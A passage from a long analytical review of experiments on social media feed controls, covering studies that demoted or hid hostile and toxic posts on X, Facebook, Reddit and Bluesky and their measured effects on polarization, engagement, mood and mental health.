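Meta now appears to comply with all the orders, according to Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026), although the company has taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. In March 2026 the campaign network EDRi (2026) raised the same legal question in a complaint that YouTube makes its option without profiling hard to reach.

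The Dutch changes also came close to a randomized offer. Meta introduced the new controls on January 6, 2026, but about 4 percent of users kept the old interface until mid-March while the company checked for technical faults. If Meta picked those users at random, it could compare the two groups to learn how much an accessible, lasting control raises take-up. It could also compare their satisfaction, though any difference would again combine the effect of the feed with the effect of being offered the control.

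In the United States, a legal settlement will give teenagers a similar choice. Meta (2026) announced the agreement with 52 attorneys general on August 26, and it took effect the next day, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Users under 18 in the participating states and territories will be able to set a feed without personalized recommendations as their default on Facebook and Instagram. Meta will remind them of the option periodically, and parents can require it.

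These terms address two weaknesses that the trials identified, since the choice will last and the reminders should bring it to more people's attention. They don't give teenagers a way to ask for less politics or less hostility. The parental option means that some teenagers will have a non-personalized feed they didn't choose, so researchers will need to separate them from those who chose it. Meta has agreed to share data from consenting users with an independent research foundation, which could make that possible.

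## Are users better off when hostile posts are hidden or moved down?

Merely offering people a filter can change how they judge a feed, so the effects of the filtering itself are easiest to see when people don't know about it. Three field experiments changed the tone of people's own feeds without telling them how. When feeds showed less hostility, partisans felt slightly warmer towards their opponents, and people spent less time on some platforms. In one experiment, they also became more anxious and depressed. Participants didn't choose the filter, so the averages include many people who would never have switched one on.

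### Moving hostile political posts down

During the 2024 presidential campaign, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reordered the X feeds of American Democrats and Republicans (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025). They did this without X's help, using a browser extension that changed the feed before it appeared on screen. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the method in full.

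When a participant opened the "For You" feed, the extension intercepted the posts and sent them to the researchers' server. Software there picked out the political posts, using a broad definition that covered officials, activists, social issues, news and current events. A large language model then checked each political post for eight attitudes:

- partisan animosity
- support for undemocratic practices
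- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people
- a wish to keep a social distance from opponents
- a biased reading of politicized facts

A post got one point for each attitude it expressed, and the researchers counted it as hostile if it scored four or more. A post that only mocked the other party could score one or two and stay where it was. The model scored only political posts, so the control affected only hostile posts about politics.

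The team ran two experiments side by side, and 1,256 people completed one or the other. In the first, with 727 people, the extension moved every hostile post far down the feed for a random half of participants. In the second, with 529 people, it added hostile posts to the feeds of a random half. These posts came from other participants' feeds and were matched to the user's own politics. Everyone saw their ordinary feed for three days before the changes, which lasted seven days. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team removed nothing because "there might be censorship concerns". A user who scrolled far enough would still reach the demoted posts.

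The researchers surveyed people the day after the study and also placed short surveys in the feed itself. All these scales run from 0 to 100, and the changes are relative to people whose feeds stayed the same:

| Outcome | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the study | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth towards the other party, in the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
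| Anger, in the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, in the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The effects on warmth did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. The estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 2.11-degree gain runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

The 2.11-degree effect means that someone who had rated the other party 25 would now rate it about 27. Piccardi and colleagues equate this with about three years of change in American polarization. They divided the effect by the long-run rate at which Americans have cooled towards the other party, which they put at roughly 0.7 degrees a year. The comparison conveys the size of the effect, but it doesn't mean that a week of re-ranking undid the causes of three years of polarization. Nobody checked whether the warmth lasted beyond the following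 day.

The effect on mood was small and brief. The five-point fall in anger was a fifth of the distance between "none at all" (0) and "a little" (25) on the scale. Calm and excitement did not change. After the study, the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they said they had felt various emotions on social media that week.

The two experiments produced effects of similar size, even though moving posts down cut people's exposure to hostile posts by 91 percent and adding posts raised it by only 23 percent. The similarity may be due to chance, given the wide intervals, or the inserted posts may have stood out because X had not picked them for that user. It could also mean that the first few hostile posts cause most of the harm. If so, a slider set halfway would bring much less than half the benefit.

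Milli and colleagues found that people, when asked, mostly kept posts attacking their opponents in their feeds. Piccardi's second experiment, which added such posts from the user's own side, suggests that they make people colder towards those opponents and angrier while they read.

Engagement did not change significantly. The researchers take this as a sign that platforms could adopt the method with little downside, but I would put it more cautiously.

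People reposted 0.46 percent of posts and liked 4.15 percent when hostile posts were moved down, compared with 0.74 percent and 4.96 percent when they were not. These differences could be due to chance, but a week-long study of this size could easily miss a drop in engagement that a company would care about.

Someone who turned on a control like this could expect to feel slightly less angry during a half-hour on X and perhaps slightly warmer towards the other party. Only the reduction in anger clearly benefits the user. The benefit might be larger for people who choose the control because hostility bothers them. It might also be smaller, because they would know about the filter and could judge the remaining posts more harshly. By contrast, 74 percent of these participants noticed no effect on their experience.

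### Hiding toxic posts on three platforms

*How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (ProMarket, 2025), by a co-author of the second experiment, explains that platforms earn money when users view and click on advertisements. If hostility keeps people scrolling, a company has a reason to withhold a filter or make it hard to find.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested the effects of hiding toxic content in 2022 with 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Their browser extension recorded ordinary use for two weeks and then, for six weeks, hid toxic posts, comments and replies from about half of the participants. It hid anything with a toxicity score above 0.3. The score is a software estimate of the share of people who would call a text toxic, so this low threshold could hide posts that most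 people might see nothing wrong with.

The extension hid 6.6 percent of what the platforms tried to show, and the average toxicity of the remaining material was 73 percent lower than in the control group. Use changed as follows:

| Daily measure | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active time | −1.3 minutes (9%) | No significant change | −0.6 minutes (7%) |
| Advertisements | −2.3 (27%) | −0.6 (6%) | Not measured |
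| Comment sections opened | −0.6 (24%) | −0.6 (13%) | Not measured |
| Toxicity of the user's own posts | −30% | −25% | No significant change |

The advertising figures count the few advertisements that the extension hid, so the fall reflects people scrolling less. At the 2022 price that the researchers cite, $6.72 per thousand views, Facebook would have lost about 65 cents per user over the six weeks. The sum per user is small, but losing a quarter of its advertising views would matter to a company. The evidence is firmest for Facebook. The fall in Twitter advertisements is only marginally significant, and so is the fall in engagement across all three platforms under a more cautious calculation of uncertainty.

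People spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other sites where the extension hid nothing, mainly other social media. Someone who filters one app may therefore spend more time on an unfiltered one, which is an argument for controls that work across platforms.

A filter aimed at toxicity still reduces use of a platform much less than abandoning personalized ranking does. Kalra (2024) ran an experiment with 5 million users of a TikTok-like platform in India, replacing algorithmically ranked posts with random ones for some of them. Exposure to toxic posts about minorities fell by 27 percent, but use of the platform fell by 35 percent.

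Participants' own posts were less toxic when the extension showed them fewer toxic posts, even though it did not edit what they wrote. A hostility control can therefore help people who don't use it, although measures of user satisfaction capture little of this benefit.

### When people click on what they would rather avoid

The lower engagement might mean that the filter made users worse off, since they chose to use the product less. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested that reasoning in a separate survey experiment with 4,120 American adults. Participants transcribed sample posts as practice for a possible paid task. One group saw a post declaring hatred of Black people, while its comparison group saw the same sentence about Mondays. Another group saw an obscene insult, while its comparison group saw a mild version ("You are very misguided").

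People who saw a toxic version were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, compared with an average of 34 percent, although doing so earned them nothing. The increase was 9.4 points for the hateful post. The researchers then asked how much pay people would want for transcribing 100 more posts. Those who saw the hateful post asked for $0.62 more, on an average of about $13.60, and rated the posts as less entertaining, which suggests that their extra clicks were not a sign of enjoyment. The obscene insult did not change how much pay people asked for, and they found it more entertaining than the polite version.

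Curiosity can draw people into a discussion, but the evidence that they would pay to avoid it is thin, because the price difference is no longer significant without the participants from a pilot study. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues revised their abstract in May 2026, they kept the finding about curiosity and dropped the statement about welfare. The six-week experiment is also inconclusive about welfare. Participants who had the filter reported no significant difference in well-being and put no higher value on keeping the extension, but only 384 people answered that survey.

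If people spend less time on the app with a filter on, the filter hasn't necessarily failed. The survey suggests that people would want to treat hatred and swearing differently, which a single toxicity score doesn't allow.

### A filter that worsened mental health

Two of the same researchers later helped run an experiment that used clinical questionnaires, and the result was the opposite of what most people would expect. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks, first during the 2024 election campaign and again in summer 2025. The main analysis covers 664 people.

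The researchers assigned 60 percent of participants to a toxicity filter with a threshold of 0.33. For half of these participants, the extension also hid posts that treated other people as inferior or as outsiders. The remaining 40 percent were controls. Half of them kept their usual feed, and the extension hid random posts from the other half at a rate meant to resemble the filter's. The random-removal group is the best feature of the design because it separates the effect of losing toxic posts from the effect of losing posts in general.

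Participants reported how often they had symptoms of anxiety and depression over the previous two weeks. Those with the filter got worse by 0.15 SD on the combined index. On the raw scales, anxiety rose by 0.7 points out of 21 and depression by 0.9 out of 24. About 31 percent of participants started above the usual cutoff for moderate symptoms on at least one scale, and the filter raised that share by 12 percentage points. Random hiding had no significant effect.

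The size of the effect is a reason for caution. In earlier experiments cited in the study, people who gave up Facebook improved by 0.06 to 0.09 SD. If the study's estimate is right, hiding about 8 percent of posts harmed users roughly twice as much as quitting Facebook helped them. The confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.25 SD, so the true effect could be much smaller.

Still, the result is hard to dismiss, because the researchers registered their main comparison in advance and the two rounds gave similar estimates. More than half of the 1,394 people who enrolled are missing from the main analysis, but the filter did not make people more likely to drop out. Symptoms were still 0.13 SD higher at twelve weeks, though that estimate is less precise.

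### Why a calmer feed might be lonelier

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the filter removed social connection along with hostility. A reader can still learn what her friends are arguing about from a friend's rude post, and can see from an angry post by her own political side that others share her cause. Of the possible explanations they measured, loneliness changed most, rising by 0.34 SD. Anger and the fear of missing out barely changed.

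The differences among users fit this explanation. The harm was 0.17 SD for people who mainly used Facebook and 0.21 SD for those who mainly used X, but almost nothing for those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics more than around friends. It was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers and for people who saw the other party as evil or less than human. It was also larger for Democrats and Republicans than for independents.

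The filter also mostly removed attacks by the user's own side. On each platform, roughly three-quarters or more of the toxic political posts with a clear leaning favored the user's party. People in Milli's study tended to want such posts, so a filter built from the user's own preferences, rather than imposed by someone else, might leave them in place.

The loneliness result is weaker than the main one. Only the second round of participants answered the loneliness questions at both the start and six weeks, which leaves about 170 people. In the first round, people with the filter were not significantly lonelier at twelve weeks, and combining the rounds reduces the estimate to 0.21 SD. The differences between kinds of users are correlations, because the number of friends in people's feeds was not randomly assigned.

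Another explanation is that the filter was too crude. Swearing can sharply raise a post's toxicity score, even when friends are swearing at each other affectionately. If many of the hidden posts were jokes and complaints from people the user liked, the loneliness may come from a poor definition of toxicity. Having users rate a sample of their friends' hidden posts would help to settle this.

### What someone who chooses a filter can expect

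The three experiments differ in ways that could explain why one found relief and another found harm:

| | X, 2024 | Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, 2022 | Facebook, X and Reddit, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts affected | Hostile political posts | All toxic posts and comments | All toxic posts and comments |
| Treatment | Moved down | Hidden | Hidden |
| Length | 7 days | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Effect on the user's feelings | Less anger and sadness in the feed, no lasting change | No clear change in well-being | More anxiety, depression and loneliness |

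The results are compatible because people can feel less angry while reading and more isolated after six weeks. Users also still see friends' rudeness about other subjects when political posts are moved down. But the studies used different measures, and no experiment has compared hiding posts with moving them down over the same period. The longer Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which tested different changes to feeds, found no effect on well-being in its pooled results.

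The average harm doesn't show how a filter would affect people who want one. If a fifth of the participants in the mental-health study would have chosen a filter, and it left their symptoms unchanged, an average harm of about 0.19 SD among everyone else would still produce the overall result of 0.15 SD. The filter could even have helped that fifth, if it harmed the others more.

Selection could also make the harm larger, if anxious people are more likely to turn on a filter and a filter is worse for them. The estimated harm rose from 0.05 SD among people who started with the fewest symptoms to 0.22 SD among those who started with the most, though that difference could be chance. The obvious next experiment is to offer the filter to a random group and measure the same symptoms.

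The samples add to the uncertainty because all three studies relied on volunteers who installed an extension and used social media on a computer, and many more of them were Democrats than Republicans. The X study also excluded the quarter of otherwise eligible people whose feeds were less than 5 percent political. The toxicity studies left phones unfiltered, so a control inside the app would affect more of what people see. The recruitment materials hid the purpose of the filters, which made for a cleaner experiment but kept out volunteers who wanted to avoid toxicity, the people a real control would attract.

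Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest changing moderation rather than ending it. Platforms could cover toxic posts with a warning that users can click through, let users set their own thresholds, and treat posts from friends more leniently. All three ideas would give users back some choice. They are sensible guesses, but the experiment did not test them.

### The case for lowering hostility instead of politics

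Before the re-ranking began in the X experiment, 32 of every 100 posts that participants viewed were political, and about 11 of those 32 were hostile by the researchers' definition. A perfect topic control would remove all 32, including about 21 that didn't meet the definition and that a perfect hostility control would leave in place.

The six-week experiment suggests that a feed can be made less hostile while keeping about as much politics in it. The researchers used a language model to sort what participants saw into 26 subjects. The share about law, government and politics had not changed significantly, although most of the toxicity was gone.

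Platforms may also accept a control on hostility more readily than one on all political content. In the X experiment, political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. Replacing a hostile political post with a calm one might therefore reduce engagement less than replacing it with a nonpolitical post. This argument applies better to partisan hostility than to toxicity in general, because the toxicity experiment found a loss of engagement on Facebook.

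The mental-health result is the strongest objection to hostility controls, but it doesn't support topic controls. If people suffer because they lose touch with what their own side and their friends care about, a filter that removes all politics could cut them off from more of it. Nobody has given the same questionnaires to people using a topic control, so its effect on loneliness is unknown. Someone who is tired of politics will still want a topic control, even if the posts are polite.

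No one has yet tested the design that looks most promising on this evidence. It would move hostile posts from strangers down the feed, leave friends' posts where they are, and keep every post available to users.

### Hostility that people need to see

A calmer feed could make people think the world is better than it is. The mental-health study partly tested this by asking participants how often various kinds of discrimination occur in everyday life. After six weeks, the answers of people with the filter differed from the control group's by only 0.02 SD, so filtering out toxic posts did not lead them to think discrimination had become rarer.

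But people need more than general beliefs. The attitudes scored in the X experiment include support for political violence and undemocratic practices. A reader loses little by missing a stranger's post that expresses such support, but a candidate's post doing so may be the most important thing a voter could learn about him. The scoring method looked only at the text, so it did not account for who wrote the post. A crude filter could also catch a journalist's post that quotes the candidate's words to condemn them.

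People who are targets of hostility sometimes need to see it for their own safety. Suppose a school board member receives forty abusive replies, one of which mentions her street. A filter that hides all forty spares her distress, but it also hides the reply she should report to the police. A tool similar to the extension in the mental-health study could do this, since that extension hid toxic replies in public conversations on X, though it left direct messages alone.

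An unfiltered feed also misrepresents public hostility. Milli and colleagues found that hostile tweets made up a larger share of the political tweets in Twitter's algorithmic feed than in a feed of the newest tweets. Undoing that amplification would mean cutting the hostile share by about a sixth, but the experiments went much further. One cut people's exposure to hostile political posts by 91 percent, and another hid nearly all toxic posts.

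A control could keep most of the benefit and lose less of the information by exempting posts by officials and candidates, sending possible threats against the user to a separate folder, and showing how many posts it had moved or hidden. With a count, the school board member would at least know that something was happening, and she could decide whether to look or ask a friend to look for her.

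## What did longer tests of alternative feeds find?

A week of calmer posts is a short test because users may need longer to change whom they follow and how often they open the app, and any early effect may fade. Three other experiments changed people's feeds for seven weeks or more, two around the 2024 US election and one on X in the summer of 2023. None tested a topic control, and participants didn't choose their feeds, so the results are closer to the effects of a default than to those of a slider that users set themselves.

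### Five feeds on three platforms

The largest test was the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the project from which MySky grew. It covered 9,386 American users of Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025. A browser extension sent the top posts in each feed to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before they appeared on screen. A control group of 2,729 people kept the platforms' own ranking.

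The researchers held a competition for new ranking algorithms, from which they took three, and added two of their own. Each was tried on roughly 1,300 to 1,450 people:

- **Uprank Bridging** ordered posts and comments by traits that MySky also rewards, such as reasoning and respect.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** used the same scores but took points off for toxicity and for divisive rhetoric such as fearmongering and scapegoating.
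- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of posts with ideologically surprising ones. The instructions to the language model that chose them gave the example of Texas producing more solar energy than California.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced posts about political and social issues with others on such issues that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to value.
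- **Add News** inserted posts from 95 reliable outlets, a quarter of them from left-leaning sources, a quarter from right-leaning ones and half from moderate ones. These made up at most 15 percent of the posts a user saw in a day.

The second of these feeds is the closest to a hostility control. Its formula was

*score = bridging − ½ × divisive rhetoric − ½ × toxicity*

For example, a passionate post about rents might score 0.6 for bridging, 0.4 for divisive rhetoric and 0.2 for toxicity, while a duller one scores 0.4 for bridging and 0 for the other two. Uprank Bridging would put the passionate post first. Deductions for divisive rhetoric and toxicity would lower its score to 0.3, putting the duller post first instead. In practice, both bridging feeds moved posts by about 30 percent of the list's length, or 15 places in a list of 50.

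None of the five feeds was designed to reduce political content. One of them, Diverse Approval, added political and social posts when needed to keep them at 15 percent or more of a user's feed.

### A small fall in polarization

Across all five feeds, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations (SD) compared with the control group, with a margin of error that puts the reduction between almost nothing and about 0.05 SD. The measure combined feeling thermometers with questions about how comfortable people were having friends in each party. On the thermometer alone, the average gap of about 40 degrees narrowed by 1.5 degrees, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

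About half of that improvement came from participants warming slightly to the other party, which is the change most people would hope for. The rest came from participants cooling towards their own party, although neither change is clear by itself. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, which makes it less likely that the cooling was part of a wider disillusionment. Empathy for the other side and support for partisan violence did not change significantly.

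The feeds differed more in their side effects than in their effect on polarization. In this table, bold marks results that are significant at the 5 percent level, and a negative figure for experiences means that people reported worse ones:

| Feed | Polarization (SD) | Reported experiences (SD) | Facebook, minutes a day | X, minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
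| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **+0.48** |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | **+0.36** |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | **−0.51** |
| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | +0.19 |

Two of the five feeds, the one that lowered toxic posts and the one that added news, each reduced polarization by a statistically significant amount. But testing five feeds makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance, and neither reduction would remain significant after a strict correction for this. The results also don't establish that lowering hostile posts matters more than raising kind ones. Uprank Bridging, which did not lower hostile posts, had little effect, but the difference between the two bridging feeds could easily be due to chance.

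The effects on time spent were small and differed by platform. In the paper's combined figures, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. These figures almost exactly match the results for the two bridging feeds. The five separate estimates for X average about 0.13 minutes, so the rise of 0.32 probably describes the bridging feeds better than the whole set.

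The increase on X is surprising, because a platform that ranks posts for engagement should lose engagement when outsiders rearrange its feed. The researchers take it as a sign that X's algorithm was not serving the company's commercial interests as well as it could. That is plausible, given how heavily X has rewarded replies. But the extension recorded only desktop use, so some of the changes could reflect people switching between their computers and phones.

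The researchers expect larger effects if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, because the change would reach phones and give writers a reason to be more constructive. But some writers would learn to imitate whatever the classifier rewards, so the effect of a full rollout is hard to predict.

### What users noticed and what they learned

The survey on experiences asked whether, on each platform, people had recently had a meaningful connection, learned something useful, come across something that affected them negatively, or seen content that was bad for the world. The combined score fell by 0.038 SD, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The researchers suggest the score fell because bad news is unpleasant, people dislike having their preconceptions contradicted, and posts from unfamiliar accounts may crowd out ones they value. The last reason can't be enough on its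 own, because Diverse Approval also inserted posts from unfamiliar accounts and had almost no effect on the score. People may mind posts from strangers less when those posts appeal to people in both parties.

Well-being did not change overall, or with the feed that moved toxic posts down, where the estimated effect was 0.003 SD with a margin of error of about 0.05. This is reassuring because hiding toxic posts in another experiment raised symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 SD, and it fits the idea that moving posts down is safer than hiding them. But the two studies used different questionnaires. This one asked whether people had felt cheerful, calm and rested, which may not detect the same problems.

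News knowledge did not improve either, even among people whose feeds contained extra news. In each survey, participants saw five headlines, some of them altered, and were asked which events had really happened. Most people hear the main headlines somewhere during a presidential campaign, so five such questions may not be sensitive enough to detect what a feed adds. Knowledge did fall by about 0.15 SD among participants who were not Democrats. This was one of many subgroup comparisons and could be due to chance, but it is worth testing again with a longer quiz.

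Participants took the last survey in January 2025, after three to four and a half months with a changed feed. Only 3,739 people completed it, although dropout was similar across the groups. The sample was 62 percent Democratic. Recruitment involved screening more than 250,000 people and cost over $400,000, which helps explain why independent tests of this size are rare.

### Does a better feed need less politics?

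Add News put more news into people's feeds during an election campaign, and polarization fell by about as much as it did when toxic posts were moved down. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that political content itself causes polarization, which would predict that people would dislike their opponents more. In an earlier experiment by Levy, which the researchers cite, people who subscribed to news outlets from the other side also became slightly less polarized, by 0.03 SD.

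A company that wants to reduce polarization could therefore change which political posts people see without reducing the amount of political content. This is also a reason to doubt that a general topic control would help, since it would make news reports less visible too.

The case is weaker than it first appears, though. The software chose news that resembled what each person's feed already contained, so someone who followed football may have received sports reports. The added posts also displaced others. A person who reads 40 posts might see six from news outlets and never reach six others, some of which would have been hostile. The benefit could have come from not seeing those posts rather than from seeing the news. A comparison feed with the same number of added posts about cooking would have helped separate these explanations.

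Users whose feeds had added news also reported worse experiences, and they were no better informed. Someone who turns the politics slider down because the news makes her miserable may be right about what suits her, even if the same setting would be a poor default for a country.

### A quieter feed on Bluesky

The second experiment used Bluesky, which allows outside algorithms. Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026), in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, recruited 2,000 active users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and randomly assigned each to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. *Nature* accepted the study as a registered report, meaning referees approved the plan before the researchers collected data. Of the 1,834 people who logged in to their assigned feed, 1,475 completed the study.

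One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, as large platforms do. The second showed the newest posts first. The third, called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of people who post extremely often, and ranked toxic posts lower and constructive posts higher.

The third feed lowers toxic posts, which makes it partly a hostility control, so its results can't be credited only to turning down the most prolific accounts. Brady leaves this out in Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), where he describes the feed as "evening the playing field for user voices" without judging content.

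The engagement-based feed contained more moral outrage and more politics than the chronological one. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that these increases, the largest in the study, were roughly 37 percent before the election and nearly 80 percent after it. Kellogg Insight reports that after the election, the engagement-based feed had 57.3 percent more political posts than the chronological one. If 25 of every 100 posts in a chronological feed were political, about 39 of every 100 would be political in the engagement-based feed.

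The diversified feed contained less content that was toxic, outraged or political than the engagement-based feed. It had less political content even though its design did not target politics, which suggests that better ranking could remove some unwanted politics without a topic control.

Much of the toxicity came from strangers' posts. Brady and colleagues found that toxicity peaked at 15.8 percent of popular posts from outside a user's network, compared with 10.0 percent of posts from accounts the user followed. This supports the suggestion that a hostility control should treat strangers' posts more strictly than friends' posts.

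The diversified feed contained slightly less constructive content than the engagement-based feed, despite a rule that favoured it. The researchers traced this partly to posts that combined a reasoned argument with moral outrage, which made up about 10 percent of the posts that software had labelled constructive. Very frequent posters also wrote more constructive posts and more toxic posts than other people, on average, so ranking their posts lower removed some of both. If a platform offered separate sliders for "constructive" and "less outrage", each would probably offset some of the other's effect in the same way.

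### Enjoyment and the wish to stay

After the election, people with the diversified feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than people with the engagement-based feed did. This is some evidence that a calmer feed can be at least as enjoyable. The questions covered whether people looked forward to using the platform and meant to continue after the study, so the answers are closer to a stated preference than to a passing mood.

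The evidence on actual use is less helpful. Brady and colleagues found no significant difference in how often people logged in, but the study required everyone to log in twice a day. The feeds also did not significantly change how often people liked, shared or posted divisive material. That was rare to begin with, and for most kinds of content the data could rule out only very large changes, such as a fall of more than 50 to 70 percent, while a company would want to know about much smaller ones.

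### How hostile other people seem

An engagement-based feed may also distort what users believe about each other. In the Bluesky experiment, people with that feed perceived more dislike of the other party within their network than people with the chronological feed did, particularly after the election. According to one referee's summary of the study, the chronological feed also lowered users' own animosity, although that analysis was exploratory.

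Before the election, people with the engagement-based feed had more toxic posts in their feeds than people with the chronological feed. Unexpectedly, their estimates of how common toxic political content was on Bluesky were 3.75 percentage points lower. They also rated other users' acceptance of posting such content about five points lower on a 100-point scale, and they became less accepting of it themselves.

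Brady's explanation is that toxic posts attract rebukes, so people who see many fights conclude that their network disapproves. Alternatively, people who see a lot of hostility may reserve the word "toxic" for the worst of it. That would be the opposite of the effect Alqabandi and colleagues found, in which people who had asked for a cleaner feed judged ordinary posts more harshly.

The study counts the engagement-based feed's effect on perceived acceptability as an error, because people with that feed underestimated participants' tolerance of toxic posts. This error may be beneficial, since a community that overestimates its own disapproval of abuse may behave better. The diversified feed made judgments of acceptability more accurate, according to Northwestern University. It did not significantly improve people's estimates of how common moral, emotional and partisan posts were.

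### Turning X's algorithm on and off

The third experiment compared X's two existing feeds, the algorithmic "For you" feed and the chronological "Following" feed. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned users to one of the feeds and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. The study was completed by 4,965 people. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and off separately.

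Switching on the algorithmic feed moved people's opinions to the right. Compared with users who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. They also gave higher priority to issues like immigration, crime and inflation. Across all the questions on policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Republicans and independents seem to have accounted for most of it.

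A likely reason is that the two feeds showed different content. Posts by political activists appeared 27 percent more often in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and posts by news organizations appeared 58 percent less often. The algorithm also increased conservative posts more than liberal ones. A well-informed user would ask for nearly the opposite mix, with less politics and more news.

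People who switched the algorithm on were also 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow at least one conservative account, and the increase was clearest for accounts run by conservative activists. People who switched it off did not significantly change their opinions or the accounts they followed.

Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the study can't show directly whether the change in opinions would have reversed. But Gauthier and colleagues examined what newly exposed users would have seen if they had returned to the chronological feed. Their feeds would have contained 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never left it, because the algorithm had changed which accounts they followed.

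The difference between switching on and switching off could have another cause. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and more educated than the rest. Adjusting for the known differences did not change the result, but these people may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as wanting more control.

This matters for sliders because a slider changes how posts are ranked but not which accounts a user follows. Someone who turns politics down after years on an algorithmic feed still follows the activists she found through it, so their posts can still appear. A control could help by listing the political accounts she follows and offering to mute them. The finding also suggests that a new user's first feed may matter more than a setting she finds three years later.

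### The effects side by side

The table adds the one-week re-ranking experiment on X.

| Experiment and change | Time with changed feed | Political feelings and opinions | Use of the platform | Users' experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues: hostile political posts moved down on X | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party | No significant change in engagement | Less anger and sadness while reading |
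| *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*: five feeds combined | 3 to 4½ months before the last survey | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees narrower; polarization down 0.027 SD | Facebook −0.37, Reddit −0.20, X +0.32 minutes a day | Reported experiences down 0.038 SD; no change in well-being |
| Brady and colleagues: engagement-based instead of chronological feed | 8 weeks | Network seems more hostile to the other party | No significant change in logins | More outrage and politics in the feed |
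| Brady and colleagues: diversified instead of engagement-based feed | 8 weeks | More accurate sense of whether others accept toxic posts | No significant change in logins | More enjoyment after the election |
| Gauthier and colleagues: algorithm switched on | 7 weeks | Opinions 0.12 SD more conservative; no change in polarization | Engagement up 0.14 SD | No change in well-being |
| Gauthier and colleagues: algorithm switched off | 7 weeks | No significant change | Engagement down 0.06 SD, not significant | No change in well-being |

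The 2.1-degree change was in warmth towards the other party alone. The 1.5-degree change was in the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties, and about half of it came from people cooling towards their own side, so the two results are less similar than they look.

### Why the results differ

The experiments that reduced polarization selected posts for their tone or quality. Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once. On X it brought in more news and fewer activists, but any hostile posts from followed accounts remained. The experiments that Meta ran with academics during the 2020 election, which also changed the order or the sources of posts, had no detectable effect on polarization either. Piccardi and colleagues suspect that earlier attempts failed because they didn't act on the polarizing content itself, and later results mostly support this. The exception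 is Add News, which reduced polarization while leaving hostile posts in the feed.

Chronological feeds also differ in which posts they include. X's version showed posts from accounts that people had chosen to follow, while the Bluesky experiment used posts from across the whole network, so a finding about one may not apply to the other.

The strength of the treatment also varied. The one-week experiment moved most hostile political posts out of view and excluded people who saw little politics on X. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge accepted such people, so we would expect a smaller average effect. Its effect was also smaller, and no longer significant, among people who hadn't used X at all before the study. This is only weak evidence that such changes matter most on X, because the effect was as large as in the full sample when the researchers also included people who had used X only a little.

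On Bluesky, the same engagement-based algorithm amplified outrage and politics about twice as much after the election as before it. Millions of new users were joining at the time, and accounts created after the start of September posted somewhat more outrage than older ones. A slider tested in a quiet spring could also work quite differently around a November election.

Finally, the studies' results differ partly because they measured different outcomes. On X, seven weeks of using the algorithmic feed changed people's views on Trump and Ukraine but not their feelings about the two parties. Someone can come to care more about crime and less about the climate without changing how much they dislike Democrats. A company that tested X's feed only for polarization would have concluded that the feed had no political effect.

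## What do people stop learning when politics leaves their feed?

The alternative feeds in the longer experiments still contained plenty of politics. A slider turned well down would remove much of it, including news that users would otherwise come across by chance. The closest evidence on the effect of losing that news comes from experiments that removed shared posts from people's feeds or paid people to leave Facebook. Those people knew slightly less about recent events but voted about as often as everyone else. The loss of knowledge is probably larger for people with no other regular source of news.

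### News that people meet by accident

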